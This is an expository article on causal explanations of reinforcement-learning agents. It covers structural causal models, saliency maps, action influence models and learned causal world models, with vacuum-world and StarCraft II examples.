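# Causal explanation of reinforcement-learning agents, and whether explainable world models must be less accurate

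## What does it mean to explain a reinforcement-learning agent causally?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward. Researchers have used it to train game players, robots and driving systems. Most current agents choose their actions with a neural network, and nobody can tell the reasons for an action by reading the network's parameters. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to supply those reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. A causal explanation, one kind among many, describes what an action changes, what those changes cause, and how the sequence leads to reward.

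### Agents, rewards and policies

A toy example, the vacuum world, is enough to introduce the vocabulary. It comes from *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence*. The world has two squares side by side, each clean or dirty, and a vacuum cleaner on one of them. At every time step the cleaner takes one of three actions: Left, Right or Suck. Sucking cleans the square under the cleaner, clean squares stay clean, and a move into the wall leaves the cleaner where it is.

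The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the machine's position and the condition of both squares. The *reward* is a number that the agent receives at each step; Russell and Norvig award one point for every clean square. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that the agent uses to pick an action in each state. A simple policy for the vacuum world is to suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square.

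An agent does not try to maximise the next reward but the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86 now, and one that arrives after 17 steps is worth 0.84. With γ = 0, the agent maximizes only the immediate reward.

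Suppose the machine stands on square 1, which is clean, while square 2 is dirty. All three actions earn one point on this step, so they differ only in what follows. If the machine goes right, it can suck on the next step and earn two points on that step and every later one, for a return of 19 if γ = 0.9 and the run never ends. If it wastes this step on Suck or Left and then acts optimally, the return is 18.1. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, considered the biggest problem facing a learning agent to be how to judge the action just taken when its effects may be far-reaching, and anyone who wants to explain the action faces the same problem.

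There are two broad ways to learn a policy. In *model-free* learning, the agent never represents how its environment works. Q-learning, a standard example, keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state and corrects it a little after every step. The vacuum world has eight states and three actions, so 24 numbers are enough. Among them, the 19 for Right and the 18.1 for Suck rank the two actions correctly but don't show why Right is better. In *model-based* learning, the agent first learns a *world model*, which predicts the next state, and often the reward, from the current state and action. It then uses the model to plan ahead or to generate practice data. The usual motive, which Murphy gives, is that model-free methods may need a great many interactions with the environment, and real interactions can be expensive. A world model is also attractive for explanation because it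 contains at least some account of what actions do.

### The vacuum world as a causal model

How readable that account is depends on its form. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) use the vacuum world to show the form they want. They start with a *factored state*, which is described by separate named variables, here position, clean₁ and clean₂. Each variable has its own equation for its value at the next time step, which is marked with a prime.

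| Variable | Equation | Direct causes |
|---|---|---|
| position′ | 1 after Left, 2 after Right, unchanged after Suck | position, action |
| clean₁′ | true if clean₁ is true, or if the action is Suck and position is 1 | clean₁, position, action |
| clean₂′ | true if clean₂ is true, or if the action is Suck and position is 2 | clean₂, position, action |
| reward | the number of clean squares after the action | clean₁′, clean₂′ |

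This is a *structural causal model*: a set of variables with one equation for each, giving its value from its direct causes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the full definition, which also allows background variables that lie outside the model and follow a probability distribution. If the real machine failed to pick up the dirt one time in ten, the equations for clean₁′ and clean₂′ would include a random variable for that failure.

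The *causal graph* is the diagram of such a model. It has an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first appears in the second's equation, and the variable at the tail of the arrow is a *parent* of the one at its head. An arrow means that a change in the parent, with all the other inputs held fixed, can change the child. It need not do so every time: position matters to clean₁′ only when the action is Suck and square 1 is dirty. (*Action influence models*, a variant for agents, let the arrows depend on the action for this reason.)

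The missing arrows are as informative as the ones present. Four inputs and three next-state variables allow twelve arrows, and the vacuum world needs eight. No arrow runs from clean₁ to clean₂′, because dirt does not spread. A *dense model*, in which every predicted variable may depend on every input, could make the same predictions, but a reader could not tell from its arrows that the cleanliness of one square does not affect the other's. In a world with dozens of variables, the difference is much larger, and a *sparse graph*, one with few of the possible arrows, may be the only kind that a person can follow.

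An *intervention* is a change to the model's equations. To find out what happens if the machine sucks now, we replace the rule that would have chosen the action with "action = Suck" and leave every other equation unchanged. Leaving them unchanged amounts to claiming that the floor will respond to Suck in the same way whoever or whatever chose it, and this claim makes the model causal. A *counterfactual* also takes into account what actually happened, and describes what would have happened on that same occasion if the action had been different. Bareinboim and colleagues sort questions into three kinds: seeing, doing (interventions) and imagining (counterfactuals).

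### Why an agent's own records mislead

Observing an agent's actions and intervening on them can give different results, even in the vacuum world. If the machine follows the one-line policy and each of the eight starting states is equally likely, the average reward after one step is 1.5 whether it sucks or moves. After Suck, the machine's square is clean and the other is clean half the time. The average after a move is the same because the machine moves only when its square is already clean. If we instead choose the action regardless of the state, Suck, the only action that cleans, still yields 1.5 on average, but moving to the other square yields only 1.0, a difference that doesn't appear in the observed records.

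Correlation misleads here because the dirt under the machine is a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. The dirt determines the action through the policy and also enters the reward. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), which presents a recent method for building causal graphs of trained agents, gives confounding as the standard reason why correlation misleads.

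In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, the treatment with the lower recovery rate in the records is the better one. A physician gives treatment 1 to younger patients and treatment 0 to the oldest fifth, and age also affects recovery. The formulas include an adjustable parameter for how much worse treatment 1 is. When it is 0.1, 37.5% of the patients given treatment 1 recover, and none of those given treatment 0 do. But 40% would recover if everyone received treatment 0, compared with 30% if everyone received treatment 1.

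Correlations between state variables can be misleading in the same way. If the machine starts on either square with both dirty, it stands on the only clean square after one step and on the only dirty one after two. Position and cleanliness are perfectly correlated at both moments, with opposite signs. The policy produces both correlations, since standing on a square neither cleans nor soils it. Yu and colleagues show in an appendix that such correlations add spurious arrows to a causal graph if it is learned carelessly. They add that choosing actions at random does not fully solve the problem, because earlier transitions have already made the current variables correlated.

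This problem is smaller for an agent that acts only on its recorded state than for a physician. In another of their examples, an artificial stockroom, Bareinboim and colleagues let an unrecorded operating error affect both the manager's orders and the stock. An empty stockroom is full the next day 10% of the time when the manager chooses to leave it alone, but 82% of the time when someone forces that decision. The discrepancy disappears once an agent whose policy depends only on the recorded state replaces the manager. The chance of each next state, given the whole current state and the action, is then the same in the records as under intervention. Looking at only a few variables at a time can still mislead, and a person must do that to draw separate arrows. The one-line policy also takes only one action in each state, so its records never show what would have followed a move away from a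 dirty square, and no statistical method can recover it from them.

### What saliency maps leave out

Much of the early work on explaining agents borrowed its tools from image classification. An image classifier gives one label to one picture, and a *saliency map* explains the label by highlighting the parts of the picture that most influenced it. The map is often made by blurring or removing a patch and measuring how much the output changes. An agent's network also turns an input into an output, so the same technique can be applied to it unchanged.

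Saliency maps have proved useful for finding faults in agents. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), Greydanus and colleagues examined agents that played Ms. Pac-Man badly. Several partly trained agents appeared to be tracking the corridors, whose appearance changes as the dots disappear, as a proxy for Pac-Man's location. They were not tracking the ghosts, so they failed to avoid them.

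Problems arise when people infer an agent's strategy from the regions a saliency map highlights. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps on agents and found that the resulting explanations were often unfalsifiable and could be highly subjective. They recommended the maps for exploration rather than explanation. Practice seems to have changed little since then. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes the use of saliency maps on agents as primarily exploratory.

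Saliency methods have a more basic problem with delayed consequences, which the vacuum world shows without any neural network. Suppose the machine is back on square 1, which is clean, and square 2 is dirty. The one-line policy picks Right. A saliency method would alter the inputs one at a time. The action would change if square 1 were dirty or if the machine stood on square 2. It would not change if square 2 were clean, because the policy doesn't use the state of the other square. A saliency map would therefore highlight position and clean₁ and leave clean₂ blank. Yet the extra reward that makes the move worthwhile comes entirely through clean₂, so the map correctly shows which inputs affected the choice but not what the choice was good for.

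Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that saliency maps explain an action only as a function of the current input, whereas the causes of an agent's decision may lie in its past or future. In their example, an agent in a grid of squares must collect a key and open the lock of the same colour. It might go right because it picked up the blue key earlier, because the blue lock is its distant goal, or because it values speed above safety and is cutting across dangerous ice. None of these reasons is a region of the current image, which is all a saliency map can highlight.

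### Three things an explanation may describe

The blank over clean₂ also shows that "why did the agent go right?" is more than one question, because an explanation may describe how the environment works, what the agent does, or what the agent computes.

"Sucking cleans the square under the machine" is a statement about the environment, and it holds under any policy. "The machine sucks whenever its square is dirty" is a statement about behaviour, which an observer could establish by watching for long enough. Russell and Norvig call an agent's outward behaviour, the mapping from what it has perceived to what it does, the *agent function*. The *agent program* is the internal implementation that produces this behaviour. A lookup table, a one-line rule and a trained neural network could all have the same agent function but compute it in quite different ways.

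The three are easy to confuse. For example, the equations of the environment support the sentence "the machine went right in order to clean square 2", since going right makes cleaning possible. The behaviour seems to support it too, since the machine goes right and then cleans. But the sentence is false as an account of the computation, because the program never checked the condition of square 2 and would have moved right even if the floor had been spotless. *Faithfulness*, the agreement of an explanation with what it is meant to describe, therefore means little until one says which of the three the explanation is about.

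The causal methods in the literature do not all explain the same thing. Yu and colleagues learn equations that describe the environment, although they use them to explain an agent's decisions. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) study behaviour and its results. They randomly perturb the agent's actions while it runs, observe the effect on total reward, and fit a simplified causal model to explain success and failure in tasks that include robot table tennis. CausalXRL is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues present it as a way to explain how model-free agents make decisions, and in a strategy game they estimate how the number of units of one type affects the number of another. All of the data come from replays of the agent's games and none from inside its network, so the resulting graph describes the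 game as this agent plays it, which reflects both the environment and the agent's behaviour.

Saulières notes that researchers have not agreed on a standard taxonomy, and sorts methods by how much they explain, whether a whole policy, a particular sequence of interactions or a single action. An explanation of a single action can still be about the environment, the behaviour or the computation. The causal accounts discussed here mostly begin with the environment, because an action's later effects occur there.

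Such accounts need a world model that people can read. Explainable models have long been suspected of being usually inaccurate and of little help to an agent's learning, and Yu and colleagues set out to test this. The questions are whether a world model sparse enough to explain an agent's actions must predict less accurately than a dense one and, if so, whether the loss of accuracy is large enough to make the model unsuitable for training.

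## How does a causal model answer "why this action?"

A causal graph shows what each action can change, but explaining an action also requires rules for choosing which part of the graph to report and for comparing the action with one the agent passed over. Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) proposed rules for both in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. They knew of no earlier work that generated explanations of reinforcement-learning agents from a causal model, and Yu and colleagues later built on their work. The agents that Madumal and colleagues explain are model-free, so the causal model is separate from the agent and plays no part in choosing its actions.

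### One equation for each variable and action

In an action influence model, each equation is specific to an action as well as a variable. The vacuum world's single equation for position′ becomes position′ = 1 under Left, position′ = 2 under Right, and position′ = position under Suck. For clean₁′, the equation under Left and Right is clean₁′ = clean₁, and only the equation under Suck involves position. With three actions and three next-state variables, the model has nine equations. Yu and colleagues point out that one can treat it as a collection of ordinary structural causal models, one per action. The graph for Left then has two arrows, one from each square's cleanliness to its cleanliness one step later, and the graph for Suck has five.

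The formal definition adds a set of actions to a structural causal model. An equation F(X, A) gives the effect of action A on variable X, and the model needs one only where A influences X. Each arrow is labeled with its action. The *reward variables* are the ones with no outgoing arrows, so every path through the graph ends at one of them.

Madumal and colleagues' main example is a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which a player builds a base, trains an army and attacks an opponent. Their agent has four actions: build a supply depot, build barracks, train an offensive unit, and attack. Nine variables describe the state: the numbers of workers, supply depots, barracks and army units, the health and location of the army units, the enemy's location, and two reward variables, which count the enemy units and enemy buildings destroyed. When the agent builds a supply depot,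 the number of depots depends directly on the number of workers. The number of army units depends directly on the numbers of depots and barracks, but only when the agent trains a unit. When the agent attacks, the number of army units affects how many enemy units and buildings it destroys.

A human expert draws the arrows. Madumal and colleagues argue that the direction of each influence is much easier to specify by hand than a full model of the environment, and that data can be used to check it. The program fits the equations by regression while the agent trains. After every step, it stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. It then draws random batches from these records and updates only the equations that belong to the recorded action. For example, it uses a record of building a supply depot to update only the equation that predicts depots from workers. Madumal and colleagues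 aimed for an approximation good enough to explain particular actions, and linear regression was usually adequate.

### From a chain to a short answer

Suppose the agent builds a supply depot and a viewer asks why. The program starts at the variable that the action changes directly, the *head*, and follows the arrows until they run out:

supply depots → army units → destroyed units and destroyed buildings

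A *complete explanation* consists of every variable on this causal chain, from the head to the reward variables, with its current value. The later links hold only if the agent goes on to train units and attack with them, but the explanation leaves out these future actions. Later work in the same line of research tried to fix this with "opportunity chains", in which one action enables another.

In a large graph, a complete explanation may be too long to take in. A *minimally complete explanation* keeps only the first and last links of the chain: the head, the immediate parents of the reward variables, and the reward variables. The head gives the immediate reason for the action, and the last link gives the goal, since a reward is only a number until one knows which variables produce it. For the supply depot, the rule removes nothing, because army units are the only step between depots and the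 reward variables. If the agent had a fifth action that trained workers, the chain would run from workers through depots to army units, and the rule would drop the depots. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that other rules are possible, such as leaving out what the listener already knows, but their method assumes nothing about the listener.

The case for short answers comes from research on how people explain things to one another. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences and found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event, and instead pick one or two causes. In one example, a short story about a fatal car accident contains over 20 events and 30 causes, of which people cite only a handful. People also prefer explanations with fewer causes. When Read and Marcus-Newhall asked about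 a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea, participants preferred pregnancy as the explanation over a combination of three separate causes.

Short answers aren't necessarily right just because people prefer them. Lombrozo repeated this kind of experiment but told participants how common each disease was. They still leaned towards the single cause when the combination was more likely, although less strongly. Kulesza and colleagues varied the explanations that came with song recommendations and concluded that completeness mattered more than strict correctness for helping people understand the system. They advised making explanations complete without overwhelming the user. A rule that always cuts a chain to its two ends can avoid overwhelming the user, but it can't give a complete explanation.

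Goals are included for a similar reason. When Leddo and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of why Fred went to a restaurant, people rated "Fred was hungry" above "Fred had money in his pocket". But McClure and colleagues (2001), in *Constraints on equifinality*, found that although people preferred goals as explanations of common events, they judged preconditions to be as good or better for extreme events, over which a person has less control. Preconditions also matter more when something blocks an action, as when Fred wants a coffee but cannot afford one. This is a problem for the minimal rule in any game where early actions make later ones possible, because the rule discards the middle of the chain, which may contain the precondition the viewer is missing.

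### "Why not build barracks?"

Madumal and colleagues chose to answer "why" and "why not" questions because Lim, Dey and Avrahami had found in 2009 that users ask for these most. Miller's survey treats nearly every "why" as a "why this rather than that", with the alternative often unspoken. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) builds on the philosopher Peter Lipton's condition that an explanation of why P happened rather than Q should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. If someone asks why a program labelled a picture "crow" rather than "magpie", it helps to mention the magpie's white colouring, but not beaks or feathers, because both birds have them. This makes the answer shorter, and the explainer does not need to know every cause of the label.

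A *minimally complete contrastive explanation* applies this idea to actions. The program forms one minimal explanation for the action taken, using the actual state, and another for the alternative action, using a simulated state. It keeps the variables whose values differ between the two explanations and adds the reward variables of the action taken. In the published example, the agent has built a supply depot, and the viewer asks why it did not build barracks.

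| | Workers | Supply depots | Barracks | Army units | Destroyed units | Destroyed buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual state | 12 | 1 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |
| Simulated state | 12 | 3 | 2 | 22 | 10 | 7 |

Only the number of supply depots differs, so the explanation is the contrast between 1 and 3, plus the two reward variables. A template turns this into a sentence: building a supply depot is more desirable, in order to have more supply depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The sentence omits both numbers and doesn't mention barracks. It would answer "why build a supply depot?" equally well, which is a weakness in an explanation meant to be contrastive.

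Madumal and colleagues describe the simulated state in the second row as the "optimal" conditions for selecting the alternative action. On that reading, the answer amounts to "the agent has one supply depot, and barracks would be the better choice if it had three". The row cannot show the outcome of building barracks instead, because the number of barracks stays at 2 while the number of depots, which building barracks does not affect, rises to 3. The example therefore explains when the choice would change, rather than giving a counterfactual about building barracks with a single depot. The formal definition is closer to a counterfactual. It keeps the causes of the alternative action at their current values and simulates only the variables further down that action's chain, which do not include supply depots.

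The figure of 3 probably comes from the fitted equation for supply depots, whose only input is the number of workers. It can't be the direct effect of the action, since the agent has one depot and building another makes two. A regression on past occasions when the agent built a depot would give the number of depots it usually had when it had 12 workers. If so, "optimal" means typical for this agent, and the equation reflects the agent's habits as well as the rules of the game.

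A follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), gives the alternative state a clearer meaning. It fits a small decision tree to the agent's recorded actions, then moves the state just across one of the tree's thresholds so that the predicted action changes. In its version of the barracks question, the agent has three barracks and the contrasting value is 1.99, which means the agent did not build barracks because it already had enough. A game cannot contain 1.99 barracks, but the value marks a point where the tree's prediction switches, and the explanation is explicitly about the agent's behaviour.

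### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues tested their explanations on 120 people, but they first ran a test by computer. They reasoned that a model too inaccurate to predict what the agent will do next would be of no use to a person either. The procedure for this *task prediction* has three steps:

1. Put the current state into every equation and compute the predicted next value of its variable.
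2. Take the absolute difference between that prediction and the variable's actual value.
3. Find the equation with the largest difference and predict the action to which it belongs.

The justification is that a trained agent tries to follow the best policy, so it will take whichever action makes the biggest correction. Madumal and colleagues call this an approximation. They applied it to StarCraft II and five standard test environments, each with an agent trained by a different algorithm. The table gives their accuracies in per cent for three kinds of regression. The last column, from *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, shows how often the small decision tree trained directly on the agent's actions predicted them correctly.

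| Environment | Actions | Linear regression | Regression tree | Neural network | Tree fitted to actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 | 88.7 |
| Taxi | 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 4, continuous | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 68.0 |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 97.4 |

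In 2020 these figures were evidence that a rough causal model could predict an agent's behaviour with little computation. In StarCraft II, linear regression reached 94.7% accuracy after 0.144 seconds of fitting, while the neural network took 3.33 seconds and was slightly less accurate. Madumal and colleagues attributed the high score to the game's clear causal structure. They attributed the low score in Bipedal Walker, where a two-legged robot learns to walk, to its continuous actions, which the model could not handle accurately.

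The procedure is an unfair test of the causal model, though, because a flawless model can fail it. In the vacuum world, if dirty is coded as 0 and clean as 1, and the machine is on square 1 with dirt under it, Suck would change clean₁ from 0 to 1 and Right would change position from 1 to 2. The differences are equal, so the procedure cannot choose between the two actions, although the one-line policy always chooses Suck there. On a clean square the procedure picks the right action, because moving to the other square is the only action that changes anything. Across the eight possible states, a perfect model would score 75% if a coin toss settled each tie. If the squares were numbered 10 and 20, every tie would become a wrong answer and the score would fall to 50%, although the world and the agent would be the same.

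The vacuum world also shows that the procedure measures only the size of a change one step ahead, not whether the change is good or what it leads to. The explanations, however, depend on the whole chain from action to reward.

The procedure makes more sense if the equations describe typical levels, as the one for supply depots seems to. A difference of two between the actual and predicted number of depots would then be a shortfall, and an agent plausibly corrects its largest shortfall first. But in that case a high score shows that the equations describe the agent's habits. Madumal and colleagues wanted to know whether the models were "faithful to the problem", which is a question about the environment. Answering it would require comparing the predicted next states with the actual ones, and their results table has no such comparison.

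High and low scores are both hard to interpret for other reasons. An agent that takes one action most of the time is easy to predict without a causal model, and the table gives no score for always guessing the most common action. In Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, even the tree fitted to the agent's own actions scored only 72.8%, so the causal equations' 72.1% may reflect the agent's behaviour more than any fault in the equations. In Mountain Car, the tree scored 19 points more than the best causal equations, so the agent's behaviour was fairly regular and the largest-difference rule missed much of it.

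### What the model requires

Using separate equations for each action limits the method to a finite and fairly short list of actions. The data for each equation come only from the times the agent took that action, so rare actions have little data. Yu and colleagues say they avoid learning such a model directly because it would split the agent's experience into as many parts as there are actions, and would be impossible with continuous actions.

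The StarCraft II result also comes from a small problem, with nine variables and four actions, a fraction of the full game. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed linearity, a strong assumption that was workable at that size. Yu and colleagues consider the resulting equations too inaccurate for training an agent. Madumal and colleagues never intended them for that, so the equations' accuracy does not show whether a more careful causal model could be both readable and good enough to learn from.

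Madumal et al. and Saulières both count the hand-made graph as a weakness. Regression can estimate the strength of an arrow the expert drew, and may show that it contributes nothing, but it cannot add an arrow the expert forgot, because the missing parent variable is never an input to the equation. The method therefore works best when someone already understands the environment, and is much less useful to a person who needs the explanation to learn how the environment works.

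## Can the causal structure be learned from experience?

Yu and colleagues replaced the expert's drawing with a statistical test. Their program checks whether the agent's recorded experience supports each possible arrow, then fits an equation to each variable. The resulting world model is used both to explain the agent's actions and to generate practice data for training it. The method also handles continuous actions, such as setting an engine's throttle.

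### A test for every arrow

The program needs a factored state, and it also factors any action that has several parts. In a continuous version of Lunar Lander, for example, an action consists of two throttle settings. *Outcome variables* record events that are not part of the next state, such as a crash or the fuel burned. The user normally supplies the reward as a formula over all these quantities, so the program only has to learn how the environment changes from one step to the next.

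Let u be the inputs, meaning all current state and action variables, and v the outputs, meaning all next-state and outcome variables. The rule for drawing an arrow is

uᵢ is a parent of vⱼ ⟺ uᵢ and vⱼ are dependent given u₋ᵢ

where u₋ᵢ stands for every input except uᵢ. In other words, there is an arrow if uᵢ still helps to predict vⱼ when all the other inputs are known. In the vacuum world, clean₁ and clean₂′ may well be correlated in the records, because the machine's past movements link them. But anyone who knows the position, the action and clean₂ can already work out clean₂′ exactly. Since clean₁ adds nothing, it gets no arrow.

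Yu and colleagues check whether an input uᵢ helps predict an output with a test from *Fast Conditional Independence Test for Vector Variables with Large Sample Sizes* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2018). The test fits one decision tree to predict the output from all the inputs and another from all the inputs except uᵢ, then compares their squared errors on data not used for fitting. It repeats this on several random splits of the data and computes a p-value, the probability of an improvement at least this large if uᵢ were useless. The program draws an arrow from uᵢ to the output if the p-value is below a threshold η. A smaller η gives a sparser graph, which is easier to read, but Yu and colleagues prove that it leaves the equations with less information to predict from.

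Chalupka and colleagues found that the test became reliable only at somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000 samples. The test also relies only on average predictions, so it misses an input that changes how much an output varies without changing its mean. If a throttle setting made a lander's drift more erratic but no larger on average, the learned graph would have no arrow from the setting to the drift.

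### When the rule finds the true graph

Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the rule would give the right graph if the test were perfect. Under these assumptions, no arrows run between variables of the same time step, the rule identifies the parents of every output uniquely, and the parents are the same whatever policy collected the data. Such assumptions are common in this area. For example, *Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also rules out arrows within a time step and relies on the same "faithfulness" condition.

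The theorem assumes that the variables are known and complete, meaning that the recorded state and action determine the probabilities of everything that comes next. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (Ghosh, Paleja and Campbell, 2026) describes how a car's world model may learn that the car accelerates because the car beside it moves, when the real cause is a green light. If the records include the light, the test can remove the false arrow by holding the light fixed. If they don't, the neighbouring car is the best available predictor, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce the mistake.

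The theorem also assumes that the next-state variables are independent of one another given the inputs. Suppose a player orders a building, and the order sometimes fails for an unrecorded reason, such as a lack of room. The money is then spent exactly when the building appears. A model that predicts the two separately can get both probabilities right and still simulate a step in which the money is spent but no building appears.

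The third assumption, *causal faithfulness*, is that every independence in the data is due to a missing arrow rather than coincidence. (Here, faithfulness is a technical condition on the data, not a property of an explanation.) Yu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such coincidences are extremely unlikely, but this addresses only numerical accidents, not exact redundancy. If two sensors always show the same reading, each is useless once the other is known, so the rule drops both arrows even though at least one may be real.

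A policy can create the same redundancy. The one-line vacuum policy takes only one action in each state, so knowing the action never improves a prediction that already uses the whole state. Given records of all eight states under this policy, the rule would find five of the eight true arrows but miss the three that start at the action, producing a model of the vacuum world in which actions do nothing. The proof allows any policy, but faithfulness requires a policy that sometimes takes different actions in the same state. When Yu and colleagues collected 150,000 transitions from a trained Lunar Lander agent, they added noise to its policy.

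### Which arrows belong to which action

The tests produce one graph for all actions. To explain a particular action, the program must turn that graph into an action influence model. Yu and colleagues get this model from the way they build the equations.

Each output has its own neural network, which receives only that output's parents. The network turns every parent state variable into a vector, called its contribution, and turns the action into another. It takes a weighted sum of these vectors and converts the sum into a prediction: a mean and variance for a quantity such as speed, or a probability for each value of a discrete variable. The weight of state variable i is

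αᵢ = exp(kᵢ · q) / (1 + Σₘ exp(kₘ · q))

where the sum runs over all parent state variables. The *key* kᵢ is a vector that belongs to variable i and no longer changes after training. The network computes the *query* q from the action alone. The action's own weight is 1 divided by the same denominator, so the weights add up to one. This is a form of attention, a standard component of neural networks, restricted so that the weights depend on the action and not on the state.

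For example, suppose that for clean₁′ the product k · q is 2 for both clean₁ and position when the machine sucks. Each then gets a weight of 0.47, and the action gets 0.06. When the machine goes left, suppose the products are 3 for clean₁ and −3 for position. The weight of clean₁ rises to 0.95, and the weight of position falls to 0.002. The program keeps only arrows whose weight exceeds a second threshold, τ. With τ = 0.1, position would correctly be a parent of clean₁′ under Suck but not under Left.

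However, the weights are only a rough guide to influence. They cannot vary with the state, so position remains a parent under Suck even when square 1 is already clean and position makes no difference. They also add up to one, so if a variable has ten equally important parents, each gets a weight of at most 0.1, and a fixed τ could remove them all. Finally, a parent can have a large weight but little effect on the prediction if its contribution barely varies.

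To build a causal chain, the program simulates H steps with the world model and uses the agent's policy to choose every action after the first. For an action in the past, it can use the recorded steps instead. It puts the variables from all H steps in one graph and draws the arrows at each step for the action taken there. On the first step, it omits arrows into variables that the action can't affect. Then it searches for all paths from the current state variables to the rewards that interest the viewer.

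In the vacuum world, this search would leave the machine's move out of the chain if followed exactly. Going right puts the machine on square 2 wherever it was before, so under Right, position′ has no parent among the state variables, and a search that starts from those variables never reaches it. Starting the search from the action as well would easily fix this.

### Why build a supply depot?

Yu and colleagues' main example is Build-Marine, adapted from a StarCraft II mini-game. The agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible and earns a reward of 1 for each. The six state variables are the numbers of workers, marines, barracks and supply depots, the amount of money, and the game time. At each step the agent chooses which of the four kinds of unit to build, if any, and simple rules handle details such as where to put a building.

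The program learned most of the relevant rules of the game from the agent's experience. Barracks require at least one supply depot, marines come from barracks, the number of depots limits the number of marines, and everything costs money. When someone asks why the agent built supply depots, the long explanation lists every change along the chain:

| Time | Changes |
|---|---|
| At once | Supply depots rise from 7 to 11; money falls from 505 to 330 |
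| After 2 steps | Barracks rise from 1 to 3; money rises from 330 to 465 |
| After 3 steps | Barracks rise from 3 to 6; money falls to 430 |
| After 4 steps | Marines rise from 0 to 6, for a reward of 6 |

(In the third row, the published text has money "decrease" from 330 to 430, but the starting figure should presumably be 465.) The minimal explanation, which follows Madumal and colleagues' rule, includes only the prediction that building depots will raise the number of marines from 0 to 6 after four steps, for a reward of 6. A newcomer to the game would not learn from it how building depots leads to more marines.

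Unlike the earlier StarCraft explanations, this one gives dates and amounts. The simulation behind it also includes the agent's later actions, although the explanation still doesn't mention those actions.

The numbers also cast doubt on the stated reason for building the depots. Yu and colleagues take the chain to show that the agent builds depots so that it is allowed to build barracks and has supplies for marines. But the agent already had seven depots and a barracks, so it was already allowed to build barracks. With no marines yet, it may not have been short of supplies either. The arrows describe correct general rules, and the agent's reward did rise afterwards, but neither fact shows that the reward depended on these four extra depots. Showing that would require comparing this run with one in which the agent did something else.

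### How many arrows does the method recover?

Nobody has a complete list of the true arrows in StarCraft II, so Yu and colleagues built an artificial environment in which they knew them all. It has four actions, numbered 0 to 3, and five state variables. Apart from random noise, the variables change as follows:

| Variable | Next value |
|---|---|
| x₁ | x₁ + 1 |
| x₂ | x₁ under action 0, otherwise x₂ |
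| x₃ | x₃ plus x₁, x₂, 5 or 10, depending on the action |
| x₄ | 0.1x₃ + 0.9x₄ |
| clock | clock plus 10, 20, 5 or 5, depending on the action |

The equations are meant to confuse a neural network. Both x₁ and the clock grow steadily, for instance, so they are strongly correlated although neither affects the other. Yu and colleagues compared three ways of recovering the arrows for each action:

| Method | Accuracy |
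|---|---|
| Tests for one shared graph, then attention weights | 99.3% |
| Separate tests for each action | 97.0% |
| Attention weights alone, with every arrow allowed | 90.0% |

The differences between the methods are larger than their scores suggest. Each of the five variables has five possible parents under each of four actions, so there are 100 possible arrows from state variables, of which 26 are real. If the score counts all 100 equally, a graph with no arrows would get 74%. On that assumption, attention alone makes about ten mistakes, separate testing makes three, and the combined method makes fewer than one on average. Separate testing probably does worse than the combined method because it splits the data four ways.

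But this was close to a best case for the method. The records contain every variable, each noisy variable has its own independent noise, and every true effect changes an average, which is what the test can detect. Larger simulated worlds have proved harder. In Yu, Ruan and Xing (2024), *Learning Causal Dynamics Models in Object-Oriented Environments*, four earlier methods got between 90% and 95% of the graph right in a grid world where a mouse has to find food and avoid monsters. *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL* (2025) reports about 90% agreement between a learned graph and the true one.

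Build-Marine shows how attention can go wrong without the tests. When Yu and colleagues allowed every arrow, the network gave game time a weight of about 0.78 as a parent of the number of depots. The explanation would then be that the number of depots rises to 4 because the game time is 140. The agent always builds more depots as the game goes on, so game time predicts their number well, and training only for prediction doesn't favor the current number of depots as the input. The test excludes the arrow from game time because time adds nothing to the prediction once the current number of depots and the other inputs are known. In the discovered graph, game time affects only itself.

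### Arrows that the agent never revealed

The learned graph of Build-Marine has no arrow from workers to money, although workers collect the minerals that pay for everything else. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent building too few workers for the effect to show up in the data. An agent that trains on its own world model can make such a gap permanent. If extra workers cost money in the simulation but never earn any, the agent learns not to build them, so its real experience still doesn't reveal the effect.

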